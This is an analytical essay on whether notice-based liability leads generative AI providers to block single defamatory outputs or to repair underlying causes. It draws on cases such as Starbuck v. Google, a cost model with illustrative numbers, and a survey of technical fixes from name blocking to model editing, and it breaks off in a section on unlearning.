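# Notice-based liability and the repair of generative AI harms: single outputs or underlying causes

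## What notice-based liability is and what kinds of repair it can prompt

Notice-based liability makes a company responsible for a harm only after it learns of the harm, from a report or otherwise. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says he told Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, falsely described him as serving a life sentence. He says Google privately apologised for an unknown error. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he now alleges that a summary in September 2026 falsely described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", but no court has yet tested his evidence.

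Several laws that now apply to generative AI make liability depend on how a company responds to notice. US copyright law shields a website that promptly removes an infringing file after a complaint. A newer US statute gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images published without the subject's consent, and carmakers must recall vehicles once they know of a safety defect. A file, a photograph and a car model stay much the same between the complaint and the repair. A generative AI system produces a new answer to each request, so its provider (the company that runs the service or supplies the model) can block the answer named in a complaint without fixing what produced it. It is unclear whether notice-based rules lead providers to block single answers or to repair the cause.

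### Five rules on one scale

Liability rules differ in how early a company becomes responsible. They range from never holding it responsible, no matter what it has been told, to imposing duties before anyone has been harmed.

| Rule | What triggers responsibility | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing, even after notice | No responsibility arises, so nothing has to end it | A social network in the United States carries a user's defamatory post and owes the victim nothing |
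| Liability after notice | The company learns of a specific harm and leaves it in place | Prompt removal or blocking | A bookshop goes on selling a book after the victim of a libel in it complains |
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes harm | Reasonable care beforehand; compensation afterwards | A newspaper prints a false accusation against a private citizen without checking it |
| Strict liability | Harm from a defective product, however careful its maker | A safe product, or none; compensation afterwards | A kettle with faulty wiring burns its buyer |
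| Duties to manage risk | Offering the service at all | Nothing, while the service runs | A very large platform in the European Union must study how its service spreads illegal content and reduce that risk |

Notice-based liability often comes with a safe harbour, which protects the provider as long as it meets set conditions, such as prompt removal after notice. A provider that loses its safe harbour is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to prove a legal wrong. Graeme Dinwoodie makes this point in a 2025 review of Michael Goodyear's article *Common Law Notice-and-Takedown* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He adds that takedown, the practice of removing an item after a complaint, would survive the repeal of the statutes. In copyright, the practice grew out of a judge's 1995 decision, *Netcom*, three years before Congress enacted a more detailed version.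 American trademark law has no equivalent statute, but large platforms still have takedown policies, and Goodyear sampled those of forty-five platforms.

Under negligence and strict liability, a claimant can challenge the product itself without relying on an earlier complaint to the company. In *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh considers two routes to liability for false statements by AI. One applies when a company has received actual notice of a particular falsehood and refused to act. The other is negligence, modeled on liability for carelessly designed products. The difference matters most to private individuals. A review of the article in Jotwell explains that some of them might win on negligence without having told the company about the specific falsehood.

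Claimants have started to argue that AI products are defectively designed. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) covered a Florida ruling that let several claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, in a case that raised the question of what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product. Search Engine Journal reported a suit in which the performer MacIsaac blames a false AI Overview for a cancelled concert and argues that the product's design is defective. Such cases make two rows of the table harder to separate, because many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, a test close to negligence.

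### What it means for a company to know

Suppose a chatbot tells users who enter a certain schoolteacher's name that she pleaded guilty to embezzlement, though she has never faced a criminal charge. In 2023, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* described similar real errors by ChatGPT, which reported felony pleas that never happened and included made-up press quotations.

Actual knowledge is real awareness of a specific unlawful item or fault. The provider has it once an employee reads the teacher's complaint, checks it and sees that the statement is false. Constructive knowledge is awareness that the law attributes to someone who should have known from the facts at hand. If her complaint includes a court-records search that found nothing against her, but sits unread in a queue, a court applying that standard could treat the company as if it had read the complaint. Wilful blindness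 is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts treat it as knowledge. A manager who suspects that the teacher is right, and for that reason tells staff not to search the court records, is wilfully blind.

The kind of knowledge a claimant must prove depends on the rule. Booksellers are liable for a libel in their stock if they know of it or have reason to know, as Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. An American public figure must meet a harder test, called actual malice, by proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Having reason to know, or constructive knowledge, does not meet this test, but wilful blindness can. Volokh's example is a 1989 Supreme Court case in which nobody at a newspaper listened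 to tapes they had access to that could have cleared the man it was writing about.

Inside a large company, the knowledge also has to reach the right people. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false statements by its AI tools, and in July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The judge explained that a public figure must ultimately trace actual malice to the individuals responsible for the publication. Starbuck's letters had gone to Google's legal department. Adams let the claim continue because it was possible that the letters had reached the staff who police the outputs and that those staff had done nothing, but the judge did not find that this had happened.

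A harder question is which fact the company must know. A provider may know that its chatbot produced one sentence about the teacher, that it tends to attach crimes to her name, or that it sometimes fabricates convictions for people in general. Every provider knows the last of these and concedes it in the familiar warnings that AI can make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that Adams discusses, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI knew its product could hallucinate, that is, present falsehoods as fact. He lost, partly because he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that the particular output would probably be false. If only knowledge of the particular statement counts, a provider can avoid liability by dealing with that statement alone.

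### Narrow fixes, class filters and systemic fixes

A narrow fix stops only the reported output, file, name or query. Volokh's 2023 draft in The Volokh Conspiracy works out a design for one, which he calls notice-and-blocking. The company leaves the model unchanged and adds software that checks each of its answers against a table of assertions the company knows to be false and deletes any match. Each new complaint adds a row to the table. For the teacher, the row would pair her name with a guilty plea for embezzlement.

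Volokh concedes that such a filter would miss some rewordings and block some accurate mentions of the person. He thinks it would still prevent most of the damage, because the usual danger comes from people who simply look up a name, and few of them will try to get around a filter. This is a fair reply to the worry about deliberate evasion, but it is weaker against the pattern Keene alleges, in which a later answer contains a different accusation that no row in the table would match. Volokh holds that reasonable blocking after notice should be necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for knowing defamation. On that view, a provider that installs a competent narrow fix has met its full duty after notice, and any pressure to go further has to come from negligence law or from outside the courts.

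A class filter blocks a whole type of request or output and leaves the model unchanged. The provider might refuse every question about a private individual's criminal history, or remove any sentence that asserts a conviction. This protects people who have never complained, but it also blocks some true and useful answers. Zhang (*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, 2024) describes how OpenAI stopped its chatbots from responding to queries likely to draw a biased reply, and calls the approach a "stopgap measure", partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful bias. This objection is weaker for criminal records, because whether someone has a conviction is a question of fact.

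A systemic fix changes the data, model, retrieval system, product design or release decision that produced the harm. The fix depends on the cause. If the chatbot has mixed up the teacher with an embezzler of the same name, the provider can improve how its retrieval system tells people apart. If the model invents plausible details when it lacks information, the provider can retrain it to decline to answer, or design the product to mention a conviction only when it has found a court record. The provider could also withdraw the feature until it works.

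These labels describe where the provider makes a change, not how well the change works. A careful class filter may well prevent more false claims about convictions than poorly done retraining.

### Why takedown suits a file better than a generated answer

Takedown developed around hosted files, and it works because a file has an address and stays the same. The address lets the person complaining identify the file and the host find it. Because the file doesn't change, the host deletes the same content that caused the complaint. If someone uploads an exact copy, software can recognise it because it has the same digital fingerprint as the original.

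A generated answer has neither property. A language model consists of numerical parameters and does not store finished replies. For each request, the system calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most services make the choice partly random, and the probabilities change with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any web pages the system retrieves. The provider can delete the answer the teacher complained about from its logs, but the next user may still read that she is a thief, in different words, or that she committed some other crime. To comply usefully, the provider has to predict what the system might write next and recognise falsehoods it has not yet seen. A takedown order gives little guidance on how much of that prediction the provider is obliged to do.

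### Host or author

Takedown rules also assume that someone else wrote the offending material. It seems harsh to blame a host for storing other people's words before it learns what they are. But the provider's own model generated the statement that the teacher pleaded guilty to embezzlement.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the main American immunity for online platforms, covers content that users supply. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect content an AI system generates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, if courts regard the AI as the company's own product, the company in effect becomes the "speaker". Another American ruling, *Bouck*, let claims against a platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, although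 Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision came before any findings of fact and does not bind other courts. In Starbuck's case, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on the point.

In June 2026, a Munich court went further in a case about Google's summaries, which had linked two local publishers to scams. One source for the claim was a law firm's warning notice that, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), concerned a different company. None of the pages Google cited had made the accusation. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the court held that the summaries make "independent, new, and substantive statements", that only Google can correct the system behind them, and that a disclaimer does not remove Google's responsibility.

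Authorship brings direct liability, which is responsibility for one's own statement or act. Notice then no longer creates that responsibility, though in the United States it still serves as evidence of fault, since someone who repeats a falsehood after a warning can hardly claim an innocent mistake. Direct liability does not guarantee a deeper repair either. DeepLearning.AI's *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes the Munich order as requiring Google to remove the statements immediately or pay a fine, and a provider might comply with such an order through a narrow fix.

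### What would count as evidence

To tell whether notice led the provider to repair the underlying cause of a harm, an observer needs to know what the person reported, what the provider changed, whether the harm recurred, and what other pressures the provider faced at the time. The public record rarely contains all four.

In Starbuck's case, Google's legal department received his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025, but Adams had not seen them and did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* includes nothing about what changed beyond a spokesperson's remark that the complaints mostly concern errors in Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023". "Addressed" could mean blocking a phrase or retraining a model.

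The allegations are most detailed on recurrence, meaning the same harm appearing again after notice, often in different words. Starbuck lists 22 outputs between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Four repeat the accusation that he took part in the riot at the United States Capitol in January 2021, and others contain new false claims, including a conviction for assault in 2001. The earliest came two days after his second letter, too soon for most systemic fixes, while the latest came more than two months after it. Google responds that Starbuck deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). If that is right, the outputs reveal little about what ordinary users saw. A sound test would use the plain questions that a neighbour or an employer might type.

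It would also ask the questions many times, because a few answers without the false claim after a complaint are weak evidence of a repair. Suppose that the chatbot still makes the false claim about the teacher in 2 per cent of its answers, and that each answer is independent. Twenty trials would then produce no false answers about two-thirds of the time (0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67), and an observer would need about 150 trials for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

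Even if the chatbot never repeats the false claim about the teacher, the provider may only have blocked the teacher's name. Checking what the chatbot says about people who never complained is more informative. If it also invents convictions for them less often, and still answers questions about real convictions, the provider has probably changed how the system produces answers rather than just filtering them. If it invents convictions for them as often as before, the repair covered only the teacher's complaint.

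A provider that repairs its model after receiving a notice may have done so for other reasons. Starbuck had complained publicly to Google executives on X in 2023 and 2024, and had already taken legal action against another technology company, so an improvement in late 2025 might have owed as much to publicity or litigation as to his letters. Competition may also prompt repairs. Zhang argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can reduce misinformation without notice rules, and a provider that wants accurate answers to keep its customers may retrain its model whether or not anyone complains. Dates can help separate some of these causes. A repair made within weeks of a private complaint, before any press coverage or lawsuit, is much stronger evidence that the notice prompted it than a repair made after a regulator has opened an investigation.

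## When it pays a provider to fix the cause: a cost model

If a provider can answer a complaint by blocking one output, it has a financial reason to repair the cause only if the repair costs less than blocking would. This section uses a small model to work out when repair costs less and which features of a liability rule affect that.

### Building the model

Suppose a chatbot invents criminal convictions, as in the schoolteacher's case, and harms K people a year. Each suffers a loss worth h dollars. A share r of them send the provider a valid notice, so Kr notices arrive each year. The provider answers each notice with a narrow fix, which costs c and holds with probability q. If the fix fails, the harm recurs and costs the provider D in damages, penalties and legal fees. For simplicity, each notice leads to at most one recurrence.

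The provider can also make a systemic fix. This costs F a year (a one-off expense such as retraining counts in yearly instalments) and removes a share s of the harm. Society gains if the fix costs less than the harm it prevents:

F < sKh

Under a notice rule the provider does not pay h, so it makes a different comparison. Each notice costs it c for the narrow fix, plus D in the fraction 1 − q of cases where the fix fails. Over a year that comes to Kr[c + (1 − q)D], and the systemic fix saves the provider a share s of the total. The fix pays if:

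F < sKr[c + (1 − q)D]

If the provider ignored all notices, it would pay D every time, so narrow fixes make sense as long as c is less than qD. That holds in every example below.

Under strict liability the provider owes compensation for the harm itself, with or without notice. In practice only a share e of victims recovers anything, because the rest never learn of the false statement, cannot prove it or cannot afford to sue. If the provider makes no narrow fixes, it pays Keh a year, and the systemic fix pays if:

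F < sKeh

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. The chatbot causes 10,000 people a year a loss of $2,000 each, and 2 per cent of them give notice. A narrow fix costs $100 and prevents a recurrence nine times in ten. Each recurrence costs the provider $5,000. A systemic fix would cost $1 million and remove 80 per cent of the harm. Under strict liability, 10 per cent of victims would recover their loss.

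| Who decides | Condition for the systemic fix | The fix pays if it costs less than | Does a $1 million fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | F < sKh | $16 million | Yes |
| Provider under a notice rule | F < sKr[c + (1 − q)D] | $96,000 | No |
| Provider under strict liability | F < sKeh | $1.6 million | Yes |

The provider leaves the cause in place only under the notice rule. It receives 200 notices at an average cost of $600 each, or $120,000 in total, and the systemic fix would save it 80 per cent of that, or $96,000. Spread over everyone the chatbot harms, the $120,000 comes to $12 a person, while each person loses $2,000.

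Now suppose that narrow fixes prevent a recurrence only half the time and that a recurrence costs $53,088, the civil penalty that can follow a breach of the American 48-hour rule for intimate images. The average notice then costs $26,644, and the systemic fix saves the provider about $4.26 million, so the provider makes the fix even though the rule still depends on notice and the same 200 people complain. Neither change would have been enough alone, since the systemic fix saves $416,000 if only the reliability of narrow fixes changes and about $865,000 if only the cost of a recurrence does.

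### What counts as a repetition

The probability q depends partly on which later outputs the law counts as repetitions. If only the same sentence counts, a filter that matches that sentence will almost never fail in the legal sense. At q = 1, the systemic fix saves the provider only $16,000, however high the penalty. A stay-down duty, which requires the provider to keep equivalent material from reappearing, lowers q even if the filter is unchanged, because a paraphrase now counts as a failure. A wider duty might cover a false accusation of a different crime against the same person, which is what Keene alleges against Google.

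A better narrow fix can therefore weaken the provider's incentive to fix the underlying cause. With the penalty at $53,088, raising q from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the saving from $4.26 million to about $101,000. The better narrow fix helps the 200 people who complained but not the other 9,800.

The closest published model reaches a similar result for copyright. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that chooses how strict to make its upload filter and can escape liability by removing whatever a copyright owner reports. As long as removal costs less than damages, the platform always removes reported files and never pays damages. Notices then affect its choice of filter mainly through the cost of processing them, which corresponds to c. The platform disregards both the harm from undetected infringing files and the losses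 to users and uploaders when the filter blocks lawful work, so the filter may be too lax or too strict.

De Chiara and colleagues propose a payment to the state for each justified notice, which generally rises as the share of infringements that come to light falls. The underlying principle, set out by Shavell (2008) in *Liability for accidents*, is that if injurers pay only some of the time, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of paying. In the example, one victim in fifty complains, so each valid notice would have to cost the provider $100,000 in all for its interests to match society's. If the law relied only on penalties for recurrence, and fixes held nine times in ten, each recurrence would have to cost $999,000. A legislature would struggle to defend such sums for a $2,000 loss. It would also need to know how many victims stay silent, and De Chiara and colleagues concede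 that their scheme requires the regulator to have a great deal of information.

### The value of fewer reports and less knowledge

The provider saves money whenever a victim doesn't report. In the high-penalty version of the model, the systemic fix costs more than it saves if fewer than 47 of the 10,000 victims report. A provider that hid its complaint form behind several menus, or insisted on the exact prompt and time of each answer, might cut reports from 200 to 40, making it cheaper to leave the cause unfixed. Such obstruction is hard to prove because some of these demands have legitimate uses, since staff can hardly check a complaint that does not identify the output.

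Investigation is costly for the same reason if the law treats whatever the provider discovers as notice. With the original numbers, if a free audit of the chatbot's answers revealed half of the 9,800 unreported cases, the provider would know of 5,100 cases, which at $600 each would cost it $3.06 million. The systemic fix would then save money, but the fix and the remaining cases would together cost the provider about $1.6 million a year, compared with $120,000 without the audit.

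Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, calls this the major flaw of rules that depend on knowledge. He cites a 1999 newspaper report that eBay chose not to screen auctions before they appeared, to avoid learning anything that could make it liable. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, cite the same criticism of Europe's safe harbours, that they create "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity".

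The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly closes the gap, because a company that never commissions a general audit has no particular statement in mind. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) argues that courts should go further and distrust any "self-imposed inability to detect or deter". It compares this to taxi companies' practice of putting each cab in a separate corporation to limit what an accident victim can collect.

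It is uncertain how strongly this incentive affects AI companies. They test their models for commercial reasons, and few would stop to avoid libel claims. The incentive probably affects how they test more than whether they test. A company can measure how often its chatbot invents convictions by asking about fictional people, without identifying any real victims. If a company is liable only for particular statements it knows about, this testing creates no liability, but searching for real victims does. Hamdani proposes combining the knowledge rule with regulations that specify how much monitoring a provider must do, and making the provider liable if it does less.

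### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability does better in the example partly because of the value chosen for e. If 5 per cent of victims recovered their losses, the systemic fix would save the provider only $800,000, so the provider would leave the cause in place. At 0.6 per cent, strict liability would be no stronger than the original notice rule. Such low figures are plausible, because many people who would fill in a form would not sue over $2,000. Shavell notes that victims have no reason to sue when a suit costs more than the harm, even where the threat of suits would have prevented the harm cheaply. He also reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. For small losses spread over many people, strict liability would probably need group actions or fixed statutory damages to have much effect.

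Shavell shows that in simple cases negligence and strict liability both lead to the right level of care, although a court applying negligence has to work out what that level is. Suppose a court held that reasonable care included the systemic fix. A provider that skipped the fix would owe $2 million to the victims who recover damages, while a provider that made it would owe nothing, even to people the fix failed to protect. The $1 million fix would therefore cost less than the liability it avoids. A notice rule resembles a negligence standard that covers only one precaution, the response to a report, and does not cover the design of the product.

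Shavell points out that negligence fails to control conduct that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. A court can ask whether a provider adopted a known safeguard, but it can hardly say which research the provider should have funded three years earlier. If nobody yet knows how to stop a model from inventing criminal convictions, a provider that leaves the problem unsolved may not be negligent, but strict liability would still give it a reason to look for a solution.

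### Gatekeepers and suppliers

Much of the economics of online liability concerns gatekeepers, firms that can block other people's wrongdoing. Lichtman and Posner, who write about internet providers and computer viruses, list Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* among the sources of the standard account. On that account, gatekeepers need not be liable if the law can reach the wrongdoers, the wrongdoers can pay, and everyone involved can shift responsibility by contract. If any of these conditions fails, liability becomes attractive when the gatekeeper can detect or prevent the wrong. Liability can also be useful when prevention is impossible, because a firm that pays for accidents will raise its prices and do less of the risky activity. Lichtman and Posner treat these points as prerequisites for liability and think the final decision should depend on the facts of each setting.

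The argument from control is stronger when the provider's own model wrote the accusation, because there is no anonymous author. The gatekeeper theory fits better when a user deliberately asks an image generator for a fake intimate picture and has no money to compensate the victim.

Hua and Spier analyse a platform that can screen out harmful firms at a cost. If those firms cannot pay for the damage they do and the platform is not liable, it does not screen. Liability prompts it to screen, or to charge a price that keeps harmful firms away. The case for liability is weaker on a retail platform, where customers who understand the danger will pay less. If they can see how carefully the platform screens and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary. The schoolteacher, by contrast, may never have used the chatbot, and its customers lose little when it defames her. Zhang's argument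 that competition reduces misinformation is therefore more convincing for errors that hurt users than for errors that hurt other people.

AI also separates the company that hears about a harm from the company that can repair the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the supplier earns fees from them. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model. If a notice rule applied only to the agency, the agency could adjust its own chatbot while the fault remained in the model its competitors also use. *Data Governance for Generative and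 Agentic AI* (2026) applies to the same problem Shavell's analysis that a party that could reduce the harm but bears none of the loss will tend to do too little. In its example, the employee who approved the final step is held responsible, but the designer of the faulty retrieval system is not.

A single price for a systemic fix also leaves out the possibility of a partial one. In Tsoy's model, accidents fall as the amount of safety training data grows, but the curve flattens, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A provider facing that curve would stop when the next reduction in accidents cost more than it saved. A weak notice rule might therefore lead to a little retraining instead of none.

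### When liability removes useful answers

Hamdani objects to strict liability mainly because a provider would pay for the harm its service does while receiving only part of the benefit. He describes how Yale University blocked the music-sharing service Napster on its network in 2000, immediately after the band Metallica sued the university. Yale avoided the legal risk, but its students lost access to the service.

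The same thing can happen in the model. Suppose the chatbot's answers about people earn the provider $1.2 million a year and are worth $30 million to users. Under strict liability, the provider would spend $1 million on the systemic fix and still owe victims $400,000, so it would do better to withdraw the feature. Withdrawal would prevent $4 million of remaining harm but lose users $30 million in value. Under the original notice rule, the provider would keep the feature, because complaints cost it only $120,000.

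The provider could also use a class filter that refuses every question about criminal history. Suppose this costs $50,000 in lost business and prevents 70 per cent of the harm. Under strict liability, the filter leaves the provider $1.35 million better off, while the systemic fix leaves it only $600,000 better off. The provider will choose the filter unless the lost business exceeds $800,000. The filter would be justified even under the original notice rule, because it saves $84,000 on complaints. Strict liability can therefore also leave the cause in place, with the filter withholding true answers along with false ones. With the $53,088 penalty and fixes that hold half the time, the provider would have reason to adopt both the filter and the systemic fix, provided the fix also removed 80 per cent of the harm that got past the filter.

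Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that economics no longer justifies broad immunity for platforms, partly because automated monitoring is now feasible. This is a good argument against immunity, but cheap monitoring also makes class filters cheap, so it does not by itself favour deeper repairs.

Economists disagree about how to prevent over-removal. Hamdani would adjust the liability rule to the service, for instance by reducing penalties where the provider loses revenue on each item it removes. Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses create benefits they cannot charge for. Restaurants, for example, bring customers to neighbouring shops but must still follow the health code. They would keep liability and subsidise the service. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability may be below the full uncompensated harm, because a platform that pays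 for all of it can screen too much. For AI, a subsidy would keep a threatened feature running, but the provider could still choose the cheap filter unless the payment depended on useful answers.

Volokh adds the cost of litigation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he warns that companies must pay to defend even weak claims, that insurers may refuse to cover them, and that small entrants will suffer more than rich incumbents. Companies may also limit their models' output about real people. He notes that American law imposes design liability on other industries despite similar costs, but he finds it hard to decide whether to extend it to reputational harm. Tsoy finds a comparable trade-off in safety regulation, where minimum standards raise investment in safety but strict ones may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

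### False reports

The model counts only valid notices, but a provider also receives false ones. An embezzler who pleaded guilty may report a true answer about himself as false. If blocking costs $100 and checking the court record costs $300, a provider that loses nothing by blocking a true statement will block it without checking. *Section 230* (2025) describes how American courts feared this result, known as the heckler's veto, when they gave platforms immunity even after notice.

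False reports may be more dangerous for generated answers than for hosted posts. Someone whose post is removed can object and ask the host to restore it. When a chatbot stops mentioning a real conviction, there is no author to object, and an employer who needed the information will not know it is missing. False reports also do not encourage the provider to make a systemic fix, because a more accurate chatbot would still mention the conviction that a convicted embezzler wants to hide.

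De Chiara and colleagues propose penalizing senders when a platform successfully challenges their notice, with the penalty tied to the damages the sender could have collected. They warn that making platforms liable without such a penalty may backfire. Their senders are copyright owners with automated detection systems, who have the means to check before they complain. A private person who finds a false claim that she was convicted of a crime is in a weaker position, and the prospect of a penalty might keep her from reporting it. That would lower r and give the provider less reason to repair the cause.

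## What a provider can change after a report, and how well each change holds

The cost model took the price and reliability of each fix as given, but in practice both depend on where the provider intervenes. Software may screen a user's request, a search system may fetch web pages, the AI model writes an answer, and more software may screen the answer before the user sees it. The provider can change any of these stages, replace the AI model or switch the service off. Companies publish little about what these changes cost, so the last column below gives only rough orders of magnitude for a large provider.

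| Change | What the provider alters | Time and cost of one change |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or phrase | A list that software checks before it shows an answer | Minutes to hours; almost nothing |
| Block a query | A list that software checks before the model runs | Minutes to hours; almost nothing |
| Filter a class | Rules or a second model that screens requests or answers | Days to weeks; a small cost on every request |
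| Correct a source | The pages or records that the search system supplies | Hours to days; staff time |
| Edit a fact | A small part of the model's parameters | Minutes of computing; days of testing |
| Fine-tune or unlearn | Many parameters, through further training | Hours to weeks; mostly testing |
| Retrain | The training data and all the parameters | Months; many millions of dollars for a leading model |
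| Withdraw | Which model or feature users can reach | Hours to days; lost revenue and lost usefulness |

### Blocking a name: ChatGPT in late 2024

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. People soon found other names with the same effect, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and Mayer. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output before it reached the user. Willison (2024) points out that the filter affected only the consumer apps. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers containing the names, so the block was outside the model.

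Several of the six had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name OpenAI blocked. He was the subject of lurid fabrications in March 2023 and, Willison writes, settled with the company out of court. 404 Media recounts that Turley, a law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment on a trip that never happened and had cited a newspaper article that did not exist. By contrast, an OpenAI spokesperson said that one of the company's tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. OpenAI declined to say whether the flag resulted from a European request to delete personal data.

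The block was very effective for someone in Hood's position, at least in the app, because ChatGPT cannot defame a person whose name it cannot write. But it caused problems for other people. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* notes that many men are called David Mayer, and the filter blocked the name regardless of which one was meant. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who entered the name as their own in ChatGPT's settings and found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it. An employer using ChatGPT to summarise job applications would have had the same trouble with any applicant called David Faber. Ars Technica also warned that strangers could exploit such a block to disrupt other people's sessions.

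OpenAI soon unblocked Mayer's name, and ChatGPT began to reply that the name could refer to several people. The other five names still produced errors when Entrepreneur tested them. The episode is good evidence that at least one large provider answered some complaints with the narrowest fix available. OpenAI may also have been making its later models less prone to invent accusations.

### Blocking queries and filtering whole classes

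A query block stops a request before it reaches the model. It fails when a different request brings up the same subject. A block on questions about whether the schoolteacher has a criminal record would not stop a request for short biographies of everyone at her school, and the false claim that she was convicted could appear in hers.

A class filter usually relies on a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to recognise a type of request or answer. The provider chooses how suspicious an item must look before the filter stops it, and a lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless material. The amount of harmless material blocked depends heavily on where the provider applies the filter. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of invented convictions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of sound answers. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented conviction, then among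 a million answers the filter stops 950 false ones and 9,990 sound ones. If the provider applies it only to answers about a named person's criminal record, and one in ten of those is false, then among 10,000 answers it stops 950 false ones and 90 sound ones.

A well-targeted class filter can therefore be a reasonable repair, and for some harms it is probably the best one. An image generator that can draw real faces and naked bodies can combine them into a fake intimate picture of a real person. Each ability has legitimate uses, such as portraits and medical illustration, and removing either from the model would sacrifice many of them. A filter that detects the combination blocks the harmful pictures and little of value. A provider can also install it while working on a slower repair. Disputes over xAI's chatbot Grok, song lyrics and cartoon characters all involve filters of this kind.

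A filter's classifier does worse on languages, wordings and image styles that were rare in its training examples, so the provider has to keep testing and updating it. The filter also protects only the products that include it, so the same output can appear elsewhere if the provider sells access to the unfiltered model or lets people download it.

### Correcting the sources of a search-based answer

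If a web page that the search system retrieves falsely calls the teacher an embezzler, the provider can stop retrieving it, or the publisher can correct it and the provider can refresh its copy. Either change covers more than a phrase filter, since it affects every answer that would have drawn on the page, however the user words the question. But another site may carry the same story, and the model may have learned it in training.

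Correcting the cited pages doesn't help when they are accurate and the summary is wrong. In the Munich case about Google's summaries, none of the cited pages had made the accusation against the publishers, so they contained nothing to correct. Google would have had to change how the system tells similar companies apart, or have it check that a cited passage supports each claim.

### Editing a single fact

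Model editing is meant to change one fact inside the model without retraining it. The best-known method, ROME, treats part of the network as a memory that links a subject, such as a person's name, to associated facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ROME as adding one new association through a "rank-one update". The update changes a table of weights W to W + uvᵀ, where the vector v picks out the subject and u supplies the new content. A later method, MEMIT, spreads related changes over several layers.

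Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates with a question about which fictional universe Superman belongs to. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalisation is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Specificity is how often its answers to unrelated questions, such as who hit the most home runs in baseball, stay the same. Generalisation matters most for a notice rule, because an edit with high efficacy but poor generalisation is in effect a narrow fix, even though it changes the model.

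High scores on all three can still mislead. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) took edits that had apparently succeeded and tested the same knowledge in another form. After an edit about an actress's mother tongue, for example, the model had to judge whether a sentence stating her mother tongue was true or false. Every editing method did significantly worse on such questions, even though the questions were about as hard as the originals. This is probably because the edit had taught the model to produce certain words after a certain cue. An edited chatbot might then say that the teacher has no convictions, yet agree with a user who states that she pleaded guilty. *Factual Access States* also cites a 2025 benchmark, QAEdit, on which edits held less well under natural questions, in free-form answers and after a series of earlier edits. The weakening after earlier edits is a serious problem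 for a provider with thousands of complaints.

Newer studies of editing report better results. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step with an updated fact. Across three models, it reports more than 80 per cent accuracy on facts written as ordinary prose, and better results than earlier methods on reworded questions and questions that combine several facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) edited the latest models with several older methods, used the models as ordinary chatbots, and found that the edits generalised unexpectedly well. This may be because the earlier tests, rather than the methods, were partly at fault. If so, editing may be more useful to providers than research from 2025 suggested.

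Even a reliable edit suits some complaints better than others. It can replace an outdated fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. But if the model invents a new crime for the teacher each time someone asks, the provider has no single wrong fact to replace.

### Removing learned material

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on material the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers.

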